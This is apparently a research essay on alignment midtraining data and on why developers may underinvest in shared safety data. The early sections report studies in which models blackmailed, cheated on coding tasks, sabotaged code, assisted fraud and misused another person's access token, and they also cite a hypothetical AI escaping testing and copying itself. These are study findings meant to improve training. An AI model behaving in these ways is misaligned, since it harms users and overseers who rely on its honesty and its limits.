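Minder and colleagues tried to cover a wider range of situations by inserting short first-person comments into 51 million ordinary web documents, about a tenth of all pre-training documents. The comments averaged 53 tokens and reacted to the preceding text in light of a written list of the assistant's principles. Among models given identical post-training, the comments reduced risky choices in moral dilemmas by only about two points at 1.7 billion parameters, but by 18 points at 3 billion. Small experiments may therefore understate the benefit,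 though two models aren't enough to establish a trend, and the larger one also trained on five times as much text.

Timing mattered in one study but much less in the other. When Minder and colleagues added the comments only at the end of pre-training, choices in the dilemmas didn't improve. Tice and colleagues got most of their benefit from adding documents during the last 1% of pre-training. After post-training, that model chose misaligned options 15% of the time, compared with 13% when the documents appeared throughout. The studies used different data, models and tests, so it is hard to say why their results differ.

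Pre-training data also have to fit the post-training that follows. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, the better choices in dilemmas appeared only when the post-training answers matched the voice and values of the inserted comments. Tice and colleagues' best model got slightly worse during post-training, from 9% to 13%. They blame the public safety datasets they used, which cover harmful requests from users but not AIs that deceive people or seek power.

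Later training can reduce these gains. Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All the models then made worse choices in the dilemmas, although those that had seen the comments throughout pre-training still did better than the others. The success rate of direct requests for harmful content rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%. A developer that keeps updating its models may therefore need to keep using its safety data.

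Brazilek and Tidmarsh chose compassion for animals because existing alignment training includes little about it, which makes the effect of new data easier to see. They found that documents worked better than question-and-answer pairs on the same subject, and that the effect extended to compassion for people. But the documents supplied 5.12 million tokens, while the pairs supplied about 0.19 million because training on them used only the answers. The documents' advantage may therefore come from the format, the amount of text, or both.

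Kutasov and colleagues made a closer comparison by converting documents about Anthropic's constitution, the company's written account of how Claude should behave, into chats with the same content. The documents taught the model the facts better, but their advantage was much smaller on open-ended questions about its values. Documents may be a good way to teach a model what its principles are without being much better than chats at getting it to apply them.

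### What carried over to agents

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, tested the documents from Tice and colleagues on a more capable model. The researchers made three versions of a model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. They trained one on 340 million tokens about AIs behaving well, another on the same amount about AIs behaving badly, and the third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and similar problems, with no safety training.

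On the questions Tice and colleagues had written, the three versions ranked in the expected order, although the differences were smaller. In most chat tests, the versions trained on good and bad documents performed similarly, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. The three versions did not differ significantly on average across the agentic tests, which measured secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding problems.

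Anthropic's results look better at first. Kutasov and colleagues cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% using documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, and found that the benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also substantially reduced agentic misalignment by training models on documents discussing the written specification for their behavior before the usual alignment training.

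The two companies' findings conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's model also did better on a blackmail test after training on the good documents. It did not improve on agentic tests, which included cheating on coding tasks. Kutasov and colleagues likewise don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. Documents may help with moral dilemmas but do little about bad behavior that a model learns from its tasks. OpenAI also suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

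Surprisingly, documents about badly behaved AIs sometimes improved behavior. Tice and colleagues found that a model exposed to them throughout pre-training chose misaligned options 27% of the time after post-training, compared with 35% for the ordinary model. Adding them only near the end of pre-training raised the rate to about 45%. OpenAI's researchers speculate that training on documents about misalignment makes the subject more salient to a model, which then learns good conduct more efficiently. If so, some of the benefit comes from covering the situation at all, and later training can teach the right response.

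Anthropic has applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Opus 4.5, and an outside test offers some evidence on how those models behave. *AM-BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 35 workplace scenarios that combine five kinds of threat to an agent's goals with seven industries. The agent learns of the threat, and of a dishonest way to avoid it, only through the emails and documents it reads while working. In 875 runs per model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed almost no misalignment, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the most among the ten models. Anthropic had not trained Sonnet 4.6 on near-copies of its own blackmail test, so the result probably reflects something broader than practice on similar tests. But the companies' models differ in many ways besides safety data, so the benchmark can't isolate the effect of that data.

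Good results on such dilemmas don't guarantee good conduct elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.6 also had the newer training, yet it used another person's access token to open a pull request. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabeled material and coached whistleblowers while acting as autonomous agents.

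The researchers in these studies counted tokens, documents or types of environment and checked whether behavior changed, but none of them measured overlap itself. They couldn't tell whether added data failed because it missed the relevant situations or because the model learned the wrong lesson from them. Even when the data worked, the model might have learned from particular situations or from a general picture of how a good assistant behaves. A more direct experiment would keep the amount of data fixed and vary which combinations of circumstances it contains, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did with preference data, and then test an agent that can act. Researchers could use AM-Bench's grid for this, training on some combinations of threat and industry and testing on the others.

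### What the added data cost

Tice and colleagues paid about $500 to generate roughly a billion tokens with commercial models. Training one of their models from start to finish cost about $35,000. The version that added documents only at the end of training used half a billion synthetic tokens, which would cost about $250 at the same rate. If that were the only cost, developers would have little reason to underinvest.

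Minder and colleagues needed far more computing power for their text. Generating the comments took about 13,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor), twice the 6,300 they needed to pre-train the 3-billion-parameter model. At the $1.75 per GPU-hour that Tice and colleagues assume, that is about $23,000, or more than $8,000 per billion tokens. The model that wrote the comments had to read long instructions and part of a web document for each short comment. The expense would matter less for a larger model, because training a model ten times the size on the same text would take roughly ten times as much computing power, while generating the comments would take the same amount as before.

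Neither figure includes much of the work of finding the right situations. Tice and colleagues drew the questions behind their documents from about 135 existing texts, including company blog posts, essays and podcast transcripts, so other people had already imagined and published ways an AI might go wrong. Minder and colleagues used an automated classifier to find harmful web documents, but it was not very accurate. When a stronger model checked 975 documents from the classifier's most severe category, it put 2.7% in the same category and rated 61% benign. To compensate, they selected documents broadly and therefore paid for comments on many harmless ones.

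Checking the answers matters. To produce their advice dataset, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude compare each draft answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrite it. The trained model's misalignment rate was about 1% with this step and 19% without it. Skipping a similar step that improved the questions raised the rate only to 2%, which was within the margin of error. Because a model did the rewriting, improving the answers did not require a person to review each one.

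Minder and colleagues also used very little human checking for the amount of text they produced. Six of them wrote 120 reviews of 83 sample comments. They revised an automated judge about 50 times to better match those reviews, until it agreed with people's decisions to accept or reject comments about 80% of the time. They then used the judge to choose and instruct the model that wrote all 51 million comments.

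The evidence therefore only partly supports the idea that text is cheap while finding situations and checking results is expensive, because checking one more example can also be cheap. The work before mass production, such as writing the principles, choosing the situations and trying out different datasets, seems to take skilled labor. Kutasov and colleagues describe going through many versions of a dataset as one of the most important parts of their work. Developers also need new tests, since a test loses much of its value once they train on close copies of it. None of the studies estimates the cost of this labor.

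The reported costs also cover only text. To let an agent practice handling a stray login, a developer needs working software, accounts with different permissions and a way to detect what the agent did. Such an environment could cost much more than a document describing the same situation, and none of these studies reports what one costs to build.

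## Which parts of alignment work are public goods?

Calling safety a public good can be accurate for some parts of alignment work but not others. Tice and colleagues generated documents that any developer could add to its training data, but the computing power they spent on training improved only their own models.

Blomquist and colleagues classify a low risk of AI disasters as a public good, because everyone benefits from it and no one can be excluded. Among the means of achieving it, computing power, research funding and specialist staff are rivalrous and excludable, while the knowledge that safety research produces is often neither. The table applies the same two tests to more specific parts of the work. Its classifications are inferences from the definitions, and some are borderline.

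| Part of the work | Does one developer's use leave less for others? | Can the owner keep others out? | Type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | No | No | Public |
| Open datasets | No | No | Public |
| Training environments | No, apart from the computing power to run them | Yes, until release | Club |
| Held-out tests | Yes, if users train on them | Yes, until release | Club, but use can wear it out |
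| Incident records | No | Yes, until release | Club |
| Tacit know-how | The knowledge, no; the expert's time, yes | For a while | Between club and private |
| Training run on a developer's own model | Yes | Yes | Private |

Any number of developers can simultaneously use a published method, such as having a model explain its refusals. Open datasets work the same way. When Qu and colleagues release their 500 scenarios, every developer will be able to use all of them.

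A training environment costs almost nothing to copy, but the developer that built it can keep it private or license it, so it is a club good until the developer releases it publicly. The same is true of incident records, which describe what an agent did wrong and how people noticed, and of held-out tests, which a developer keeps out of its training data so that a model can't score well by memorizing the answers. Unlike the other two, held-out tests become less useful if they end up in training data after being shared.

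Tacit know-how is skill that nobody has written down, such as a sense of which draft of a dataset is worth training on. Several firms could use the same insight, but the person who has it can't work full-time for all of them. Blomquist and colleagues similarly note that anyone can adopt safety practices used inside organizations, but the expertise to carry them out may be rivalrous and, for a time, excludable.

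The training run is a private good because it uses up chips and changes only one developer's model. "Private" describes who can use the run, but the run may also prevent harm to outsiders, so a developer can spend too little even on this last row of the table.

Most of the entries under "Can the owner keep others out?" depend on what the owner decides. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, treat openness as a choice that a firm keeps making. In their model, a firm restricts access to its language model until the extra profit from further restriction equals what it would lose in future users, technology and reputation. They also score real models on a "public goods index" from 0 to 1, and OpenAI's score fell from 0.86 for GPT-2 in 2019 to 0.37 for GPT-4 in 2023. The index gives equal weight to three rough measures and covers models, not safety work, but the incentive to restrict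 access would apply to safety data too. A developer that publishes its environments today may stop when they become more valuable.

### How excluded goods get out

Firms can keep data to themselves more easily than ideas. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, study why firms hold on to data that many of them could use at once. In the 2019 working-paper version, they observe that engineers take ideas with them when they change jobs, while a firm can encrypt a large dataset and monitor who opens it. The idea of machine learning is public, but each maker of self-driving cars gathers its own driving data.

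Suppose an engineer who has worked on credential scenarios moves to a competitor. The competitor learns that its training data should include working logins that belong to someone else, but it still has to pay people to build the scenarios. This kind of leak spreads the insight without saving the industry much of the cost of covering those cases.

Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) call data "often non-excludable" in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, but they are describing data that are already available online, where copying is nearly free and nobody can trace every copy. A developer can still exclude others from a dataset for years by keeping it private, though it can't take the dataset back after releasing it.

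A competitor could also copy a well-aligned model's behavior without obtaining any data, by prompting that model with situations and training its own model on the answers. This would presumably reproduce good conduct in the situations the competitor thought to ask about, but the competitor would not learn which situations the first developer had found worth covering. For agents, the competitor would also need a working environment in which to present each situation.

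Held-out tests are different because sharing them can destroy their value. After Anthropic trained a model on near-copies of its blackmail test, the test became a poor predictor of the model's behavior in other situations. If a developer gives a test to five others and they all train on near-copies of it, the scores will provide little information about any of their models. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that data producers embed canary tokens, unique strings that show up later if a model has trained on the data. A test's owner can use a token to detect a leak, but not to restore the test's value. An outside tester can reduce the problem by running the test for developers and giving them only a score.

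Incident records should be more valuable when shared, because each developer sees only its own agents' mistakes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that private incentives turn libraries of rare failures and edge cases into a "proprietary moat", so other firms repeat errors that one firm has already discovered. In the paper's model, the cost of checking an agent's work falls as the library grows, because each resolved case serves as a template for the next. The firm with the largest library can then check new cases at the lowest cost, which makes it hard for other firms to catch up. The paper assumes this relationship and does not estimate it. It recommends that investors look for companies with incident libraries that nobody else has, but that governments treat the same kind of record as a public good.

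### Why firms hoard data they could share

A firm that sells a copy of its data still has the data, so any positive price might seem better than none. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the reason to refuse is creative destruction, the replacement of an established firm by a competitor with a better product. Each firm's sales generate data, which it can use and sell at the same time. Selling brings in revenue, but it also raises the chance that a competitor will displace the seller, which would then lose the whole value of its business. In the long run, the share of its data that a firm sells is proportional to

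1 / √δ₀,

where δ₀ measures how strongly sales of data raise the risk of displacement. If that risk becomes four times as sensitive to sales, the firm sells half as much. The benefit to everybody who could have used the data doesn't enter the firm's decision except through the price.

One example is software that helps doctors recognize skin cancer. An algorithm trained on labeled images from every hospital in the country would probably save more lives than one trained on images from a single hospital network. But no hospital gains enough from selling its images for them all to be pooled.

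Selling safety data can carry the same risk, because a developer that hands over its credential scenarios also helps a competitor sell a more trustworthy agent. Blomquist and colleagues list reliability improvements and technical alignment research among the safety work that is hard to separate from making AI more capable. They consider monitoring tools, testing protocols and incident-response procedures easier to separate. If developers hoard mainly because they fear competition, they should be more willing to share a procedure for reporting a problem than the training data that fixed it.

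The model treats data as a by-product of sales, like the logs of customers' coding sessions, so it leaves out the decision whether to pay for data, which is important for some alignment data. It can explain why firms don't share useful logs, but it can't be used to predict whether they would build a scenario that no customer has encountered.

Firms can also keep their failed results to themselves. Jones and Tonetti cite Akcigit and Liu (2016), who show that an economy wastes research when firms don't tell each other which paths are dead ends. Anthropic shared such a result when it reported how little its transcripts of bare refusals had helped, so other developers can now skip that dataset. A firm probably loses less by publishing a disappointing result than by publishing the dataset that worked.

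### Three ways for contributions to add up

How much harm free riding does depends on how individual efforts combine. Economists used to assume that they add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) set out two other rules: best shot, where only the largest contribution counts, and weakest link, where only the smallest does. If three developers contribute 5, 3 and 1 units, the group gets 9 units under the sum rule, 5 under best shot and 1 under weakest link. If the developer contributing 3 units adds one more, the sum rises to 10, but the other two totals don't change.

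Methods are close to best-shot public goods, because once somebody has found a good way to train a model, a worse way adds little. Blomquist and colleagues also classify advances in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software meets its specification, as best-shot. Such goods tend to be either fully supplied or not supplied at all. Suppose a method costs $30 million to develop and is worth $20 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $100 million, but none of them would pay for it alone. If it were worth $40 million to one of the five, that developer would pay and the other four would use the method for free. Economists call a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues apply the term to powerful states, but a very large developer could fill the same role.

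Scenario coverage is closer to the sum of what developers contribute, provided that they share their scenarios and that the scenarios differ. If one developer covers stray logins and another covers backups, a model trained on both sets has fewer gaps. Within a single situation, the best-shot rule applies again, since a second set of nearly identical login scenarios adds little. Under the sum rule, each developer has some reason to contribute but counts only its own benefit, so the usual prediction is that they will produce some coverage but too little. But developers that all train on the same pooled scenarios will share whatever gaps remain. Catalini and colleagues warn of correlated blind spots when one AI system checks another, and a common training set could plausibly have a similar effect.

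Catastrophic harm resembles the weakest-link rule, because one developer's agent may be enough to cause it. The match isn't exact, because every developer adds some risk. Suppose nine developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and a tenth has a 5% chance, all independently. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 5.9%. It falls to 5.4% if the nine all halve their risk, or to 3.4% if only the tenth does so instead.

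Theory predicts the most free riding under the best-shot rule and the least under the weakest-link rule. Under the weakest-link rule, a member that cuts back lowers the level of the good for everyone, including itself, so it can't free ride on the others' contributions. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reported laboratory experiments that strongly supported the prediction.

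This gives only limited reassurance about catastrophes, for two reasons. First, nobody gains by doing more than the least careful member, so the whole group can settle at a low level of effort as easily as at a high one. Second, Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link" Aggregator Function* shows that when members know their own costs but not each other's, there are several stable outcomes and even the best is inefficient. Developers are in roughly that position, since they rarely know what their competitors' alignment work costs.

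The other problem is that the weakest member has to care about the result. A developer that expects a catastrophe of any size to bankrupt it, or that doesn't believe the risk is real, can limit everyone's protection without free riding. A careful developer might then reduce the total risk more by giving its scenarios to the careless one than by making more for itself. This is the best selfish reason to share scenarios, although sharing helps only if the recipient uses them.

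### Doesn't reliability sell?

There is a good argument that most of the worry about underinvestment is misplaced. Customers don't want an agent that deletes their credentials. If they can see which agents do, they will pay less for those agents or buy from someone else, and developers will pay for better training data without subsidy or regulation. In the simplest economic models of product safety, buyers factor expected harm into what they will pay, and the market by itself leads firms to take the right amount of care. It can even lead them to take too much care when products are close substitutes, because a small safety improvement can win customers from a rival, and firms may spend more on it than it is worth to society.

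Cristian Trout reviews these models in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* and finds that much of the argument holds for AI. Public benchmarks and reviewers make the everyday faults of chatbots fairly easy to see. A firm that stopped its models from inventing facts would gain a large advantage, so developers surely spend heavily on the problem. Developers have likewise done extensive work to refine post-training on people's preferences, which is an alignment method, because it makes a model worth paying for. By this reasoning, many of the scenarios that an agent needs for ordinary office work are part of building the product.

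Trout marks the limits of the argument by asking who gets hurt and how often. These are Trout's examples for AI:

| | The victim is a customer | The victim is a third party |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows slightly bad advice | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted text |
| Rare and catastrophic | A coding agent puts a bug into a core platform and causes widespread shutdowns | A model escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes |

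Developers have the strongest market incentive to prevent frequent harm to customers, who notice it and can leave. The incentive is weaker when the victims aren't customers, or when the harm is a rare catastrophe, even if customers are the victims. A buyer can't easily tell whether an agent has a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing down a platform, so the safer agent may not command a higher price. The benefits of work on such risks come late and may never be visible, while a start-up has to show growth this year. Business customers may struggle to judge even less extreme risks, because the systems are complicated and change quickly.

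Trout offers suggestive evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks, including press reports of firms rushing tests for dangerous capabilities or running them after release. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, 70% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, and Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are the neglected part. But the survey measured researchers' opinions, not how much developers spend. Trout also works for a company that insures AI and recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophes, so the conclusion favors the company's business, although the company did not fund the research.

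Private and public benefits are harder to separate for training data than for accidents. If a developer trains an agent to respect ownership because customers demand it, the agent may also behave better when it comes across the controls of a power grid. How much everyday training protects against rare disasters depends on how well it generalizes, and the evidence on that is mixed.

If Trout's boundary is roughly right, the two kinds of failure discussed at the start lead to different problems. Developers have good reason to build coverage of everyday failures but also to keep it from competitors, so they will probably share too little of it. Coverage of rare catastrophes brings in few sales, so developers probably won't build it. A developer that did would lose little by giving it away and might gain, because, as Trout points out, the industry shares a reputation, much as the owners of American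 nuclear plants found after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident that one operator's failure damaged them all. The exception is material that could help somebody cause a catastrophe, which a developer should keep private for safety reasons.

### Who stays responsible

Blomquist and colleagues, a group led from Oxford, think the public-good framing is useful because it gives governments a reason to fund safety and to coordinate. But they also warn that it could weaken accountability. People now tend to hold leading developers and powerful states directly responsible for AI safety because they have the power to act. Describing safety as a good that everyone should help provide could let them shift that responsibility to others. It could also discourage private spending if companies expect to pay for advances that they then have to share.

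Their analysis is conceptual and doesn't measure either effect. Their warning is easiest to apply when the parts of the work are considered separately. They advise against spending effort on international agreements for measures that a single organization can carry out effectively, and the last row of the table is a clear example. Other firms, universities or governments could supply scenarios, environments and incident records. The developer still has to include them in its own training, check whether they worked, and hold back the model if they did not. A shared pool of data makes those steps easier, so the developer has less excuse to skip them.

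## How much less would developers supply than is best?

No study appears to have measured how far spending on alignment-relevant coverage falls below the best level. Economic models can't supply that number, but they show what it depends on and why two sensible models can give opposite results on whether competing firms spend too little or too much.

### Samuelson's condition

Because everyone can use the same unit of a public good, its value is the sum of what each person gains from it. The best quantity is the one at which

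MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC.

The amount of a shared good is best when everyone's marginal benefit (MB), what each person gains from a little more of the good, adds up to the marginal cost (MC) of producing it. Economists call this Samuelson's condition, after a 1954 article by Paul Samuelson. Bergstrom (2002), in *Allocation and Distribution*, notes that Erik Lindahl and Howard Bowen had already seen that the benefits must be added together.

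A buyer who considers only their own interest instead stops buying when their marginal benefit equals marginal cost (MBᵢ = MC). The textbook chapter *Public Goods* gives an example in which two people divide their incomes between a private good and a public one. Each takes the other's purchase as given, and both would end up better off if both bought more of the public good.

This condition is hard to apply because a government would need to know how much each person benefits, and it usually has to rely on what people choose to reveal. Bergstrom adds that the best quantity can depend on how wealth is distributed, because richer people may be willing to pay more for the same protection. The example below avoids this second problem by measuring all benefits in money and assuming that wealth doesn't affect them.

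### Five developers and one shared pool

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Five developers can buy shared coverage at a price of 1 per unit, and all five can use every unit. With G units in the pool, each developer bears harm of 100/(1 + G) from its agents' mistakes, and outsiders bear 2,000/(1 + G) in total.

Each extra unit of coverage reduces a developer's own harm by about 100/(1 + G)². A developer acting in its own interest keeps buying until this equals the price of 1, which happens at G = 9 units. If the five developers acted as a group, they would use their combined figure of 500 instead of 100 and buy about 21.4 units. Under Samuelson's condition, which includes everyone's harm, the figure is 2,500 and the best amount is 49 units.

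At 9 units of coverage, the total cost is 259: 9 for the coverage, 50 for harm to developers and 200 for harm to outsiders. At 49 units, the total is 99. Going from 9 to 21.4 units supplies only 31% of the missing coverage but lowers the total cost to about 133, which achieves 79% of the possible savings.

Outsiders have the most to gain but are unlikely to buy coverage themselves. At 9 units, a little more coverage would be worth 20 times its price to them as a group, but if there are a million of them, each would gain only 0.00002 per unit of money spent. They also may not know whom to blame for a harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

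In the example, the developers buy 9 units in total, but the split between them isn't determined. Each could buy 1.8 units, or one could buy all 9 while the others buy none. Moving money between the developers that pay wouldn't raise the total, because none of them would want a larger pool than before. *On the private provision of public goods* shows this more generally for small transfers of wealth among contributors.

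Adding more developers doesn't increase the total supply. Ten self-interested developers that each bear the same harm as before would still buy 9 units between them, although the best level rises to about 54. Supply would increase if one developer had more at stake. If one of the original five bore four times as much harm as each of the others, it would buy 19 units and the rest would buy nothing.

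The size of the gap depends on two quantities. One is the ratio of everyone's harm to a single developer's share of it, which is 25 in the original example. The other is how quickly harm falls as coverage grows. If harm is proportional to 1/(1 + G)^β, then

(1 + best G) / (1 + self-interested G) = 25^(1/(1 + β)).

The ratio is 5 when β = 1, as above, about 8.5 when β = 0.5, and about 2.9 when β = 2, so the shortfall is larger where extra data reduce harm more slowly. To put a real number on the gap, researchers would have to estimate both quantities, which the experiments on added safety data were not designed to do.

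### Rivalry and secrecy

The calculation so far leaves out how rivals' success affects each developer. Shared coverage also makes rivals' agents safer, which may help those rivals win customers or force everyone to lower prices. Suppose a developer loses 64% of its gain from reducing its own harm in this way. Its marginal benefit is then 36/(1 + G)², and supply falls from 9 units to 5. If the money it loses goes to rivals or customers, the best level is still 49 units.

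The 64% is invented, but corporate science provides evidence for the direction of the effect. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) examined 800,000 corporate publications from 1980 to 2015 and the patents that cited them. Firms produced more research when their own inventions used it, and less when rivals' inventions did. A chart note from the American Economic Association reports that citations by a firm's own patents and by rivals' patents were equally common in 1990, but that citations by rivals were twice as common by 2015. Safety scenarios may differ from scientific papers, because developers share some of the damage when an accident harms the whole industry's reputation.

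A developer can avoid helping its rivals by keeping its coverage secret. If all five developers in the example do this, each has only the 9 units it buys for itself, and the industry pays for 45. If each developer's agents cause a fifth of the harm to outsiders, the total harm is the same as when all five share 9 units, but the industry pays for 36 more units.

| Arrangement | Units bought | Units each developer can use | Total cost |
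|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, self-interest | 9 | 9 | 259 |
| Shared, self-interest with rivalry | 5 | 5 | 422 |
| Secret | 45 | 9 | 295 |
| Secret purchases later pooled, all different | 45 | 45 | 99 |
| Shared, developers' joint interest | 21.4 | 21.4 | 133 |
| Shared, everyone's interest | 49 | 49 | 99 |

In the table, requiring developers to share everything leads to a worse outcome than secrecy when rivalry is strong. Developers that had to share would buy only 5 units, while developers that could keep secrets would buy 9 each.

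Pooling the secret purchases afterwards would bring the total cost to within half a unit of the minimum if every purchase were different. If all five developers had bought the same 9 units, pooling would achieve nothing. If half of each developer's purchases were common to all five and the other half were unique, the pool would hold 27 distinct units. Real developers probably duplicate each other most on obvious situations, such as an agent that finds a stray login, and least on failures that only one of them has seen. Developers would also buy less coverage if they expected to pool it.

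### When sharing takes extra work

The example assumes that sharing is free, but other developers may not be able to use a scenario until someone has removed customers' data from it, documented it and adapted it to other scaffolding. *The Data Hydration Gap* (Besanson, 2026) analyzes a similar problem inside a single company. Teams collect data for their own purposes and decide how much work to put into "hydrating" it, which means checking, cleaning and standardizing the raw data so that other teams can reuse it.

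Each team chooses a level of generality, g, between 0 (nobody else can use the data) and 1. A team that considers only its own interest chooses

g = (s − κ/q) / γ,

or zero if the result is negative. Here s is the benefit to the team's own work from tidier data, κ is the overhead of following common standards, q is the quality of the data, and γ measures how steeply the cost of generality rises. For the company as a whole, the best choice adds (N − 1)λ to the top of the fraction, where N is the number of teams and λ is the value of the data to each other team. The gap between the two is therefore

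(N − 1)λ / γ,

as long as neither choice runs into the limits of 0 and 1.

In Besanson's illustrative case of 12 teams, s is 0.075, which is below κ/q at about 0.417, so the teams make none of their data reusable. The paper gives the best level as 0.58, but this seems to be an arithmetic slip. The listed inputs give about 10, so the best level is the maximum of 1, meaning the company would want all the data to be reusable. Making the data more valuable to other teams wouldn't change the teams' choice, because λ doesn't enter a team's own decision. A team would make data reusable voluntarily only if the overhead κ fell from 0.25 to below 0.045.

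Besanson suggests that the same reasoning could apply to separate firms, which would also face the difficulty of writing contracts with each other. Two features of the model seem to fit developers well. The developer that prepares data for sharing pays the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit, and the overhead can be high enough to prevent any sharing. In an extension of the model, the gap is largest for a team whose data matter a lot to others but little to itself. A small developer with unusual incident records from hospitals might be in that position.

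Other assumptions in Besanson's model don't fit competing AI developers. The model assumes that teams know each other's costs and benefits, which developers mostly don't. The teams also aren't rivals, and their company can order them to follow a standard or pay them to do it. Besanson's proposed subsidy would exactly correct the undersupply in the model, but the company would have to verify how reusable the data were. An outside body paying developers for shared scenarios would presumably find that even harder.

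### A provider and its customers

Tsoy examines a different relationship, between a provider that trains a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. In one example, travel agencies use a chatbot to deal with customers. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. The provider loses nothing directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

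A firm's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b / n^β,

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the penalty for having too little safety data, n is the effective amount of that data, and β measures how easily the model learns from it. With β = 0.5, a firm needs four times as much data to halve the accident-related part of its cost.

The effective amount of data is the firm's own data points plus the provider's, with only the provider's number raised to a power ρ between 0 and 1. The provider's data count for less because the firm can collect data that fit its particular business. With ρ = 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's data points count for as much as 100 of the firm's own. The model accounts for relevance only through this discount, which depends on who collected the data, not on what situations the data contain.

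The participants move in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

Each participant anticipates the later steps. The provider and the firm bargain over how to split the gain from a deal, compared with the firm going without the model. The provider's share depends on its bargaining power. The provider has already paid for its data by then, and it recovers only part of what the data are worth.

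In an illustrative case based on Tsoy's formulas, ten firms pay flat subscription fees, the provider captures half of the gain from each deal, and ρ is 0.5. A data point costs the provider $1 and a firm $20. Competition leads each firm to want an effective total of 120 data points.

| | What the provider chooses | Cheapest for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's data points | 2,500 | 10,000 |
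| What they count for at each firm | 50 | 100 |
| Data points each firm adds | 70 | 20 |
| Effective total at each firm | 120 | 120 |
| Industry's spending on data | $16,500 | $14,000 |

At 2,500 data points, one more would save the ten firms about $2 in total. The provider would receive half of this in fees, which only just covers the cost of the extra point, so it stops there. If it produced 10,000 points instead, it would be $2,500 worse off and the firms would be $5,000 better off. The firms could afford to compensate the provider, but each bargains alone and only after the data has been produced. Tsoy describes this as a collective-action problem.

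Accidents are equally common in both columns because the firms make up for the missing data. The provider's underinvestment wastes money without making the products less safe, as secret purchases did in the five-developer example. But if the provider serves so many firms that they stop adding their own data, safety depends on the provider alone. It might still collect too little, or it might collect more than is best for industry profit, because firms in fierce competition will pay a lot for an advantage.

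### Why competing customers may invest too much

As in the simple models of product safety, a firm that lowers its accident costs can take customers from its competitors. Much of the profit it gains is profit they lose, so firms generally invest more in safety than would maximize their joint profit.

Suppose five firms sell products whose similarity is 0.5 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), and β is 1. According to Tsoy's formulas, each firm aims for 53% more effective data than would maximize industry profit, but 3% less than would maximize what Tsoy calls market welfare, which also includes customers' gains from the products. If the similarity were 0.7, each firm would aim for about 4% more than the level that maximizes market welfare.

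Market welfare leaves out accident harm that the firms don't pay for. In an extension, Tsoy includes such harm to consumers and finds that it can raise or lower the best level of investment. More safety data prevents some accidents, but it also makes the product cheaper to supply, so people use it more and suffer more of the accidents that data can't prevent. The model excludes harm to people who never use the product.

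Rivalry had the opposite effect in the five-developer example, where it reduced supply from 9 units to 5. The results differ because a firm's extra data help only that firm in Tsoy's model, whereas shared coverage also helps its rivals. Customers' demand for reliable products may therefore lead businesses that use agents to do plenty of private testing but produce little data that anyone else can use.

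### Minimum safety levels

Tsoy considers two kinds of rule. One requires the finished product to reach a minimum effective amount of data. In the case above, a minimum of 100 would change nothing because the firms already reach 120. A minimum of 150 would make each firm add 100 data points instead of 70. The provider would still collect 2,500, and Tsoy proves that this kind of rule never leads the provider to collect less.

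The other kind of rule sets a minimum for the provider. If the provider had to collect 10,000 data points, each firm would cut its own from 70 to 20. The industry would save $2,500, but customers would have just as many accidents. The rule would make the products safer only if it required more than 14,400 data points, because the provider's data alone would then count for more than 120. A regulator that tested only the provider's model would see an improvement even if the minimum was too low to reduce accidents.

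Either rule can backfire if it is too strict, because firms may give up on the model or the provider may leave the market. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, with audits that work and fines large enough to ensure compliance. That assumption is especially optimistic for alignment data, because a developer could meet a minimum number of data points by adding thousands of near-copies of situations its data already covers.

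The same formulas apply to fines and subsidies. Higher fines for accidents raise b, which increases investment but reduces profits. Subsidies lower the cost of data but require public money. Dividing existing liability differently between the provider and the firms doesn't affect safety, because the provider passes its share on through higher fees.

An appendix to Tsoy's paper sketches a market with several providers instead of one and concludes that fees would fall while investment stayed the same. That seems too optimistic if each provider has fewer customers. In the paper's formulas, a provider collects more data when it serves more firms, because it can recover the cost from all of them. If two providers each served five of the ten firms in the example, each would collect only 625 data points. In the appendix, one provider's data also can't help another, so the model leaves out free riding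 between them.

### When the harm is a catastrophe

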